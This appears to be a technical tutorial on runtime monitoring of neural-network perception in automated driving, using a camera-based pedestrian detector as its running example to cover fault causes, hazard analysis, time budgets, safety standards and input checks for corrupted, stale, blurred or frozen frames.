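# Runtime monitors for neural-network perception: checking inputs, activations, outputs, timing and resources

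## What runtime monitors watch and what can go wrong

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a neural network in operation and raises an alarm when a check fails. Engineers use them where a wrong answer could injure someone, for instance in automated driving, robotics and aircraft landing systems. In these systems the network handles perception, turning camera images or lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings that other software uses to steer or brake.

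These networks need monitors because of how developers make them. Developers train a network on labelled images instead of writing rules for what, say, a pedestrian looks like. They adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers match the labels well enough, then test it on more images, usually from the same collection. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that a good score on such a test is a poor guide to performance in surroundings that the collection lacks.

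The running example is a camera-based pedestrian detector in a car. It processes 30 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and the car brakes when the detector reports a person in its path and a collision is near. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a similar public system, SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects, a network identifies pedestrians in the camera image, and SMIRK sends a brake signal when a collision is imminent. It must brake for a person standing still on the road but not for a traffic cone that the network has mistaken for a person.

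### One frame through the detector

Light passes through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters to the image sensor, which converts it into raw numbers. An image signal processor inside the camera turns these into a colour picture, and a data link carries the picture to the car's computer. The computer then preprocesses the picture for the network, for example by resizing it, removing noise or rounding pixel values to fewer levels.

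The network is a chain of layers. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write it as a composition of functions, f = f^L ∘ … ∘ f^2 ∘ f^1, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum, often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer produces candidate boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Post-processing discards candidates that score below a threshold and, where several boxes overlap, keeps the one with the highest score. The braking software uses the remaining boxes to estimate how soon the car would reach each person and decide whether to brake.

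A monitor can observe this process in four places:

- the input, meaning the frame and the data that arrive with it, before the network has done any work;
- the activations in the layers between input and output;
- the output, meaning the boxes, classes and scores;
- the computer that runs the network, including its memory, its load and the times at which programs finish.

Research on neural networks mostly deals with monitoring inputs, activations and outputs. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort the field into input, internal and output monitoring. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar division in the European aviation regulator's guidance and argues that monitors for the internal representation are missing. The computer that runs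 the network is usually left to other specialists. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults out of their tutorial and assign them to classical safety engineering under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. An engineer responsible for the whole detector cannot fully separate the two, because a fault in the computer can cause an unusual activation or a false bounding box.

### Four causes of a wrong or missing answer

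Sensor and transmission faults damage the frame before the network receives it. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists the possible failures of each component of a vehicle camera, from dead pixels to condensation, and separates failures that leave no image from failures that alter it. Altered images are the harder case for a monitor. If gravel cracks the lens, the camera still delivers frames at the usual rate, but each has the same line or pattern across it. A comparable fault on the data link would be a buffer that keeps delivering the same old frame, in which every pixel is valid but the image is out of date.

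Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can cause random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) calls the result a silent data error when it corrupts the network's output. The damage depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes it to about 0.50000006, a negligible change, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10^38. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that one flipped bit can create well over 100 false detections in an image, or remove up to about 90% of the correct ones. A bit permanently stuck at 1 can produce false detections that persist from frame to frame, which makes them easy to mistake for real objects.

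Those are worst cases. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped pairs of bits in the weights of a production driver-assistance network and drove the car in simulation. They used pairs because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a word but not two. Randomly chosen pairs caused hazards barely more often than no fault, but a small number of critical bits had severe effects. A corrupted weight stays in memory and affects every later frame until the computer reloads the network.

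Software and timing faults can occur even when the camera and memory are intact. For example, if another program occupies the graphics processor, the detector may deliver its boxes 200 milliseconds late. Each box is correct for the moment the camera took the frame, but a car moving at 50 km/h has since travelled 2.8 metres. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the car's time budget.

The fourth cause is the trained model itself. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes such errors as arising in an otherwise fault-free system. In its example, a road sign that requires drivers to stop was absent from the training data, so the network fails to recognise it and the car may drive on. A model error need not cause harm, however. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the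 car still stops.

Model errors come in four kinds, following the survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

The most ordinary errors occur on familiar data. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian on a clear day, in a scene much like thousands it was trained on. Such errors are common. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the leading detector in the survey had a mean average precision (a combined score for finding objects and placing their boxes) of only about 63%. The reason for any single error usually remains unknown.

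Unknown object classes are kinds of object for which the network has no label. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no dog category, so any label the network assigns to the dog will be wrong. Electric scooters posed the same problem when they first appeared. Abrecht and colleagues expect a typical detector to label the rider as a pedestrian. This mistake is fairly benign for a braking system, except that the rider moves much faster than someone on foot.

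Changed conditions alter how objects look but not which classes they belong to. Fog, snow and dusk change the whole image. The objects themselves can also change, as when a detector trained on summer images has to detect people in winter coats. Removing noise from the image may help with fog, but it won't help the detector recognize people in coats.

In deliberate manipulation, an attacker alters the scene or the image so that the network fails, often with high confidence. For example, black lines painted on a road can cause a network to detect them as lane markings. A monitor that handles accidental changes well may still fail here, because the attacker can design the change to evade it.

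These causes overlap. Ferreira and colleagues count a noisy sensor among the changed conditions, because the network receives a degraded picture either way. The cause still matters to the engineer, because a failing camera needs repair, whereas fog calls for a lower speed or a handover to the driver.

### Why ordinary diagnostics miss model errors

Ordinary diagnostics test whether the computer executes the program as written. A checksum confirms that the weights in memory match those the developers released, a self-test exercises the processor, and a watchdog (a timer that reacts when a program fails to report on time) confirms that the detector finished its work. All of these can pass when the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, because the computer can do the network's arithmetic correctly and still produce a "pedestrian" score below the threshold.

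Classical safety monitors avoid this problem by checking a rule about the world. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for a factory robot that must not hit anyone. It compares the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Such a rule is harder to write for emergency braking in traffic, because a simple laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use. The raw pixels contain enough information to tell the two apart, but extracting it takes a neural network, which is the component the monitor is supposed to check.

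A runtime monitor also has no labels to check the network's output against. Cheng and colleagues list four errors an object detector can make: it misses an object, reports one that does not exist, assigns the wrong class, or draws the box too large or too small. Testers can count all four on labelled images, but a monitor in a moving car has to rely on indirect evidence. This can be disagreement with a second sensor, a violation of physical law, a sudden change between successive frames, or unusual activity inside the network, which is the only one of these specific to neural networks.

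The network's own confidence score is a weak check when used alone. Classifiers commonly compute their scores with the softmax function, which divides e^(x_i), the exponential of the raw score for class i, by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The results always add up to 1, so some class can receive a high share even when none fits. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it named a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Street scenes are very different from small greyscale pictures, so the figure will not carry over, but a pedestrian detector's score warrants the same suspicion.

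### Built-in and external monitors

A built-in monitor is part of the network. Developers train the network to give an estimate of how far to trust each answer, or to give no answer when the case is doubtful. Training the monitor together with the rest of the network can improve performance on a particular task. However, according to Ferreira and colleagues, any change to the monitor means retraining the whole model, which is especially awkward for a team that starts from somebody else's finished network. The monitor is also less independent, because the same data and training process shape both the answer and the judgement on it, so a gap in the data can spoil both.

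An external monitor is a separate component that a separate safety team can build after the network is finished. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) gave an early example in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They ran the training data through a finished network again and stored the patterns of neurons that were on and off. In operation, their monitor raises a warning when the current pattern resembles none of the stored ones. The network stays unchanged, and Schotschneider and colleagues list preserving any existing certification as a main advantage of such monitors.

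An external monitor can still depend on the network it watches. Stored activation patterns are specific to one set of weights, so anyone who retrains the pedestrian detector must also rebuild the monitor. A monitor that examines only the camera image doesn't need rebuilding, but it has no information about where this network is weak. External monitors can also detect more than model errors. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) watched as few as two hidden layers and detected corruption from both memory faults and damaged inputs, with as little as 0.3% extra computing time. Their best results were about 96% precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and 98% recall (the share of errors that raised an alarm).

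### Alarms, errors and unusual inputs

For each frame, the network's output is either correct or wrong, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not. The table shows the four combinations, with invented counts for 10,000 frames, 200 of which have a wrong output.

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True alarm: 150 | False alarm: 98 |
| No alarm | Miss: 50 | Correct silence: 9,702 |

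The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that raise one, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. At 30 frames per second, the 10,000 frames last five and a half minutes, so the driver would face over a thousand false alarms an hour. Misses reduce safety, and false alarms reduce availability, the share of operating time in which the function stays in use. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measure true alarms as "safety gain", misses as "residual hazard" and false alarms as "availability cost".

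Filling in the table requires deciding which outputs count as wrong. Dario and colleagues, whose network finds runways in landing images, count the whole image as wrong if it contains a single missed or false detection. They accept a box only if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5. A stricter limit reclassifies some correct outputs as wrong, which changes the same monitor's detection and false alarm rates.

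The table does not include whether the input is unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) states explicitly that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Unusual inputs and wrong predictions do not always coincide. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs until an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 38%. The network still classified one heavily overexposed cat correctly, but it misclassified an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a frog.

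For the pedestrian detector, the cat corresponds to a person in a carnival costume whom the detector finds easily, and the frog to a man in a grey jacket whom it misses in daylight. A monitor that reacts only to unusual inputs would raise a false alarm for the costume and miss the error on the man in the jacket. Networks make more errors on unusual inputs than on familiar ones, so checking for unusual inputs has some value as a warning, but researchers dispute whether monitors should target them at all.

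## Deciding what must be caught and how fast

A monitor could check the pedestrian detector in hundreds of ways, and every check takes computing time and adds false alarms. Engineers choose among them with a hazard analysis, which starts from possible harm to people and works back to the faults that could cause it. In the running example, the safety goal is that the car must not hit a pedestrian. As part of the analysis, engineers have to turn that goal into requirements, specifying a fault, a time limit and a response for each.

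### From a safety goal to a check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports two hazards that the SMIRK team identified in a workshop. The car may miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated both hazards for severity and for controllability, the driver's ability to prevent the harm. A missed pedestrian is likely to die, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. A monitor that triggered hard braking whenever perception was in doubt would therefore replace missed pedestrians with ghost braking.

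The team's goal was that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They translated the "if" into a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than 4 seconds away, which is about 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. They translated the "only if" into a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This requirement does not cover objects that resemble the training data but are mistaken for pedestrians. SMIRK also runs its monitor only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so the monitor can cancel a braking request but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

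Numerical limits need similar care. SMIRK's pedestrian detector must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and 99% of five-frame sequences must contain no more than one missed detection. A detector that missed 7% of frames, each independently of the others, would meet the first limit but break the second, because about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses.

A monitor's requirements cannot simply be copied from the detector's. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a typical detector requirement: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near it "in their correct position". A monitor has no labels that give the correct position, so its requirement has to refer to signals it can observe.

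A monitor can observe raw pixels, but no fixed limit on their values separates "person in the path" from "clear road", because those values change when the person steps sideways or wears a different coat. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers should express the safety goal in variables from the network's input, activations or output.

A monitor for missed pedestrians could define the error as a missing box for a person in the car's path, and treat it as important when a collision is less than 4 seconds away. It could then raise an alarm if the radar tracks an object in the path at that range and the detector reports nothing there for three frames. This check only approximates the goal. A steel plate on the road can also return a radar echo and cause a false alarm, and the monitor will not catch a person whom both the radar and the detector miss.

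### Which errors matter, and when

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank faults. Ceccarelli and Secci describe its four steps: list the ways a system can fail, identify the causes and effects of each, rank the failures by probability and severity, and fix the worst. This suits a camera, whose parts break in known ways, but a trained network can miss a pedestrian even when no part has broken.

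Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted the method to perception in 2019 as classification failure mode and effects analysis, or CFMEA. CFMEA treats the classifier's possible errors as failure modes. The analyst then assesses what the car would do after each error and how severe the result would be, as Ferreira and colleagues explain. The table applies this idea to the running example, with illustrative ratings.

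| Actual scene | Detector's output | Car's action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in path, collision near | Nothing | Does not brake | Very high |
| Person in path, collision near | Box two metres to the side | Does not brake | Very high |
| Person in path, collision near | Cyclist | Brakes, perhaps at the wrong moment | Low to high |
| Traffic cone in path | Person | Brakes hard | High |
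| Person on the pavement, 70 metres away | Nothing | Drives on, correctly | None yet |

An ordinary accuracy score would count the first and last rows as the same error. Ferreira and colleagues think monitors aimed at the dangerous combinations are promising, but they found that nobody had yet explored them for machine learning.

Whether a perception error is dangerous also depends on how long it lasts. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation paired with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, an automated car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and its lidar detector runs at 10 frames per second. If the detector loses the stopped car, the automated car may stop braking and even accelerate. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, an interruption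 of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a crash. But the tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

A requirement to catch every missed frame would be pointless there. But the number 14 does not apply to the running example. At 30 frames per second, 0.48 seconds is 15 frames, and the same nine-frame memory would bring the total to 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. A person who steps out from behind a parked van has no track yet, so the memory gives no protection in that case.

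Salay and colleagues also calculated the crash risk. On test images, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Allowing for sampling error and treating misses as independent, they put the chance of 14 or more misses during an approach at no more than about 1 in 10,000. They multiplied this by how often a car meets the situation to get an upper bound of 2.2 × 10^-7 crashes per frame. At 10 frames per second, that would permit one crash in roughly 130 hours of driving. The bound is deliberately pessimistic in some respects; for example, it assumes a stopped car at every intersection.

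The calculation may be too optimistic for unusual-looking cars. The authors concede that a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. The calculation then fails in the cases where a monitor would be most valuable. I don't expect a pedestrian detector to do any better with an unusual pedestrian.

### The time budget

The fault-tolerant time interval is the longest time a fault may persist before it can cause a hazardous event. If the analysis gives 400 milliseconds for a person who appears close to the car, the monitor has to detect the fault and the car has to begin its response within that time.

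To avoid reacting to a single odd frame, the monitor waits for three suspicious frames in a row. If the fault begins just after the camera has taken a frame, the third faulty frame arrives 100 milliseconds later. The network needs 30 milliseconds to process it, and the brakes need another 200 to take effect:

400 − (100 + 30 + 200) = 70 milliseconds.

At 50 km/h the car travels about 4.6 metres in the 330 milliseconds already used. The remaining 70 milliseconds have to cover everything left out so far, including the camera's exposure time, the data link, the monitor's own computation and any wait for the processor. Waiting for five frames instead of three would use 67 of those milliseconds. The 200-millisecond delay from a busy graphics processor, described earlier, would exceed the budget by 130 milliseconds. Drivers take around a second to react to a warning, which is also too long, so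 the first response has to be automatic.

Confirming an alarm over several frames reduces false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the frames are independent. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame and independent frames, three in a row would occur about once in nine hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If each false alarm had an 80% chance of repeating in the next frame, the car would have about 140 confirmed false alarms an hour. Requiring confirmation also reduces detections. A monitor that catches 75% of faulty frames independently would flag three given faulty frames in a row only 42% of the time.

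### What the standards require

For random hardware faults, the standards give percentages. Diagnostic coverage is the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect, divided by the total dangerous failure rate:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades coverage as low at 60%, medium at 90% and high at 99%. ISO 26262 uses the same three levels for diagnostics in road vehicles. If a memory chip has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, these levels leave 40, 10 and 1 of them undetected.

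ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector fails to recognise someone in fog. It includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, then modify the function until the remaining risk is acceptable. A runtime monitor can be one of these modifications, but the standard sets no coverage percentage for it. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) note that the standard also lacks a concrete method for finding weaknesses in a system's architecture. Their method works back from hazardous vehicle behaviour to the sequences of errors in a module that would cause it.

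ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies specifically to AI in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. One clause covers deriving safety requirements for AI, including metrics and thresholds, and another covers technical safety measures in the vehicle and data collection during operation.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety across industries. It includes guidance on detecting when to switch away from an AI component and on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text, and the British catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) still lists it as current in 2026.

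The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, a successor that will set requirements, is in preparation. According to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover the use of conventional safety functions to guard a system that uses AI. Many external monitors are safety functions of this kind. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

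In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first guidance on machine learning for consultation in 2021. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) give monitoring a central role in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean. They say that an input fitting the distribution identified during development is an essential prerequisite for any performance guarantee. They also say that the report is not binding advice.

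Dividing the work by standard can leave gaps between the parts. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn that analysts usually leave out components without a safety rating, although these can contribute to hazards once AI depends on them. In the running example, one such component could be the routine that resizes each frame. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW used one framework to address hardware and software faults, performance limitations and incomplete specifications for its first system that drives itself under limited conditions.

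### Why coverage percentages do not transfer to model errors

Catching 99% of the detector's errors on a test set does not give a monitor "99% coverage", because the two figures have different denominators. Hardware engineers can list the ways a memory chip fails and estimate a rate for each, but nobody has such a list for a trained network. TR 5469 names the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. Without a specification, testers can count only the errors that their labelled images reveal.

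The share of errors caught also changes with the surroundings. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors by day and 40% at night. If a tenth of the errors occur at night, it catches 85% overall. If half do, it catches 65%, although neither the network nor the monitor has changed. Bit flips in memory do not depend on the scene in this way, though their effect on the output may.

Finally, model errors are far more frequent than hardware failures. A detector that misses a visible pedestrian in 7% of frames makes about 7,560 such errors per hour of footage at 30 frames per second. A monitor that caught 99% of them would still miss about 76, whereas the same percentage leaves the memory chip with one undetected failure in a billion hours. Most of the 76 may be harmless single frames, so a requirement for model errors should specify the situation and the duration as well as a percentage. The coverage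 levels remain appropriate for the computer's own diagnostics. A later section covers how to design tests that estimate detection and false alarm rates for the network.

### Requirements for the pedestrian detector

The values below are illustrative design choices for the running example, and no standard prescribes them. The time allowed runs from the start of the fault to the start of the response. Stronger responses require a lower false-alarm rate, because unnecessary braking endangers people, while an unnecessary message mostly annoys the driver. One false alarm in 100 hours means one in 10.8 million frames, so a per-frame false-alarm rate of 1% is far too high without further confirmation.

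The false-alarm limit for the check for non-existent pedestrians needs a different unit, and the table sets it per genuine emergency. This check responds by withholding braking, so a false alarm could leave a real person unprotected.

| Fault | Time allowed | Tolerable false alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera repeats an old frame or sends none | 400 ms | 1 in 100 hours | Rely on radar with gentle braking; warn the driver |
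| Dirt, fog or glare hides part of the view | 2 s | 1 in 10 hours | Tell the driver that pedestrian braking is limited |
| Input differs from the training data | 1 s | 1 per hour | Require radar agreement before hard braking |
| Memory fault corrupts the network | 400 ms | 1 in 1,000 hours | Discard the boxes, reload the weights, rely on radar meanwhile |
| Detector misses a person in the path | 400 ms | 1 in 100 hours | Begin partial braking |
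| Detector reports a non-existent person in the path | 130 ms, before the brake command | 1 in 1,000 genuine emergencies | Withhold hard braking |
| Boxes arrive more than 70 ms late | 400 ms | 1 in 10 hours | Discard the late boxes; switch to radar if the delay persists |

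## Checking that the input is intact, fresh and usable

A pedestrian detector will process any array of numbers of the right shape, even if the frame is corrupted, half a second old or mostly obscured by mud. Monitors therefore check the frame before the network runs. Most of these checks need only a few operations per pixel. The limits given below for the running example are illustrative.

### Corrupted, missing and late frames

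The camera computes a checksum from all the bits in a frame and sends it with the frame. The car's computer repeats the calculation and compares the two results. A common type, the 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, treats the frame as one long binary number and keeps the remainder from a special kind of division. It catches any single flipped bit and any burst of errors up to 32 bits long. Randomly scrambled data passes about once in 4.3 billion frames, so if every frame arrived scrambled, one would pass about every four and a half years.

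A failed checksum almost certainly means that some bit changed, but one wrong bit in one pixel rarely alters the detector's boxes, so an alarm on such a frame is normally false. Engineers can usually accept this, since discarding one frame loses 33 milliseconds of video. False alarms are more persistent if software alters the frame between the two checksum calculations, for example by writing the time into a corner. The check also covers only the path between those calculations. It cannot detect a cracked lens, because the camera computes the checksum from an image that already shows the crack.

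The camera also numbers its frames. The monitor subtracts the previous number from the current one, and the difference should be 1. A difference of 0 means a repeated frame, 2 means a lost frame, and a negative difference means that frames arrived out of order. The subtraction has to allow for the counter eventually restarting from zero. A 4-bit counter runs only from 0 to 15, so if exactly 16 frames go missing, the next number looks correct although more than half a second has passed. A timeout that expires after 100 milliseconds without a frame detects this loss. The counter check can raise false alarms when the camera restarts or when software deliberately skips frames because the computer is busy.

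A frame's age is the current time minus its exposure timestamp. The time budget worked out earlier had 70 milliseconds left, so limiting the age to 50 milliseconds when the network starts would leave 20 milliseconds for everything else. This check catches a frame that has waited too long in a queue, which a checksum and a counter both miss because the frame is undamaged and in sequence. The timing monitors catch a detector that starts on time but finishes late.

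The camera has to apply the timestamp at exposure. If the car's computer stamps frames on arrival, a frame that spent 200 milliseconds in the camera's buffer looks new. The camera's clock also has to agree with the computer's. A camera clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million falls behind by 3 milliseconds a minute, so after about seven minutes without correction, every frame appears 20 milliseconds older than it is. A fast camera clock makes delayed frames look newer than they are and can eventually produce negative ages, which the monitor should also reject.

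Next, the monitor compares the frame's width, height, colour channels and bits per pixel with what the network requires, and checks the smallest and largest values after preprocessing. If the network requires values between 0 and 1 and a software update leaves out the division by 255, the range check detects the error on the first ordinary frame. It does not detect swapped red and blue channels, because every value remains valid. To detect a swap, the monitor needs the frame's format label or a comparison with the usual colours of a street. A legitimate change of mode, such as a night setting with more bits per pixel, can cause a false alarm. Engineers should run this check directly before the network, because the routine that resizes each frame can corrupt it after the checksum has passed.

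### Image quality

Image-quality checks test whether the picture contains enough detail to find a person in it. The table gives simple versions. Engineers can also train a small network to mark dirty or blocked areas, but they must test that network too.

| Check | What the monitor computes | Fault it catches | What triggers it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Share of pixels near zero | Failed sensor or exposure control | Unlit garage or tunnel |
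| Saturated frame | Share of pixels at the maximum value | Exposure set far too high | Sunlit snow, tunnel exit |
| Dead pixels | Pixels whose value stays constant over many frames while their neighbours change | Pixels stuck dark or bright | Lettering or reflections that stay fixed in the picture |
| Blur | Strength of the fine detail | Lens out of focus, condensation | Empty road, plain wall |
| Blocked lens | Areas that stay the same while the car moves | Mud, leaves, ice | The car's own bonnet, clear sky |
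| Glare | Size of the largest bright patch and the contrast around it | Low sun, oncoming headlights | White lorry close ahead |
| Fog | Contrast of distant parts of the scene | Fog, smoke, airborne dust | Grey buildings at dusk |

A common blur check uses the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4I(x, y),

where I is the brightness. Take a sharp vertical edge, where brightness along a row jumps from 50 to 200. The Laplacian is 150 on one side of the edge and −150 on the other. If blur spreads the same edge over the values 50, 100, 150 and 200, the Laplacian reaches only 50 and −50, and the sum of its squares falls from 45,000 to 5,000. The monitor averages such squares over the picture and raises an alarm when the average is too low.

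An empty road on a clear day also has few edges, so it can score as badly as a blurred street. Comparing the score with those from the last few minutes helps detect a sudden fault such as condensation, but not a lens that slowly drifts out of focus, because the recent scores will have worsened too. To detect slow drift, the monitor needs something sharp that is always in view, such as the edge of the bonnet, although the bonnet will never be perfectly sharp because the lens focuses on distant objects.

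Fog makes it important to choose where in the picture to measure. In a simple physical model, an object's contrast falls with distance d as

C = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about 3/β. With a visibility of 100 metres, a person 20 metres away keeps about 55% of their contrast, while a person 78 metres away, where SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians at its top speed, keeps about 10%. A check that averages contrast over the whole frame mostly measures the nearby road and could pass this picture. The monitor should measure the part of the image where distant pedestrians appear.

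The alarm threshold should depend on the detector's performance, since the network may work well on an image that looks poor to a person, or fail on one that looks clear. An engineer can add artificial fog of increasing density to recorded frames, run the detector on each version, and set the threshold so that the alarm triggers just before the fog is dense enough to make the detector miss people at the required distance. Artificial fog only approximates real fog, so the threshold also needs checking on foggy drives.

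The monitor can also distinguish faults from passing conditions by how long they last. At 50 km/h, driving under a bridge 20 metres wide darkens the picture for about 1.4 seconds. The requirements table allowed 2 seconds for dirt, fog or glare, so the monitor could wait 1.5 seconds before raising an alarm, without raising one under the bridge. However, the car would then travel 21 metres with a blocked camera before the driver was warned. A completely black frame therefore needs a faster response, perhaps relying on the radar at once and warning the driver later.

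Black frames and stuck pixels usually indicate a fault in the camera itself. Ferreira and colleagues list two remedies for sensor faults: adjusting the sensor's settings and switching to a backup. A backup camera of the same kind helps with a cracked lens but not with fog, which affects both cameras.

### Frozen, repeated and reordered frames

Temporal consistency, the agreement between successive frames given how fast the scene can change, reveals faults that no single frame shows. The simplest measure is the average difference between corresponding pixels in two frames:

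D = (1/N) × Σ |I_t(p) − I_{t−1}(p)|,

where N is the number of pixels and the sum runs over every pixel p. In traffic D is large, because the whole scene moves. If the camera freezes and its buffer keeps delivering the same frame, D falls to zero.

Suppose an engineer collects data from moving cars, finds that D never drops below 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and sets the monitor to raise an alarm when D falls below 3. A car then parks facing a wall. Nothing in the scene moves, but sensor noise still varies each pixel with a standard deviation of, say, 2 brightness levels. Two genuine frames then differ by about 2.3 levels on average, which is below the threshold, so the monitor wrongly reports that the camera has frozen.

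Lowering the threshold to 1 would separate the two cases here, but noise varies with light, temperature and exposure, so a threshold that works at night may fail at noon. Checking for exact equality avoids this problem, because every pixel in a frozen stream repeats exactly. In a live stream with the noise above, a pixel has about a 14% chance of repeating its value in the next frame, so the chance that 1,000 independent pixels all repeat is around 10^−850.

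The comparison has to use pixels that show noise. Pixels at zero or the maximum value can stay constant in a working camera, and noise reduction or strong compression can make a dark, still scene identical from frame to frame. The monitor should therefore compare raw sensor values and ignore pixels at either limit. If most pixels are at a limit, the frame is black or saturated and the image-quality checks apply.

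Working systems also repeat frames occasionally. If the camera delivers 29.97 frames per second and the computer reads exactly 30, it reads one frame twice about every 33 seconds, or 108 times an hour. The limit in the requirements table is one false alarm in 100 hours for this fault. Requiring three repeats in a row before raising an alarm removes these false alarms. Detection then takes 100 milliseconds, which fits the time budget.

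Other freezes need small variations on the test. If only the top half of the picture stops updating, whole frames still differ, so the monitor should compare them strip by strip. If the buffer cycles through five old frames, each frame differs from the one before it, but the monitor can store a short fingerprint of each of the last 30 frames and look for matches. A frame counter may miss all these faults if the data link adds the count after the point where the image froze. An engineer can avoid this by having the image sensor write the count into the frame.

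A frozen camera in a parked car does no harm until the driver pulls away. The detector would then process an old image of an empty street while someone walks in front of the car. Running the average-difference check only when the car moves would avoid the false alarms at the wall, but would delay detection until the car was moving. The equality check can find the fault while the car is still parked.

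The car's own motion provides another test. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each small patch of the picture has moved since the previous frame. When a car drives straight ahead, a stationary patch at horizontal distance x from the centre of the image moves outward by about

x × v × Δt / Z,

where v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames and Z the distance to the patch. At 50 km/h, a patch 100 pixels from the centre and 20 metres ahead moves about 2.3 pixels per frame. If the wheel sensors report 50 km/h and the road in the picture stands still, the frames are stale. If the patches move inward, the frames are out of order or come from a rear camera connected to the wrong socket.

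Comparing optical flow with wheel-sensor readings cannot reveal a constant delay while the car's speed is constant, because half-second-old video of a moving road looks much like new video. The comparison can reveal the delay when the car brakes or turns, because the flow then changes later than the readings. False alarms occur when a lorry moving at the same speed fills the view, when snow leaves nothing to track, or when the wheels spin on ice. Optical flow also takes far more computing time than an equality test, so an engineer might compute it on only a few hundred patches of the image.

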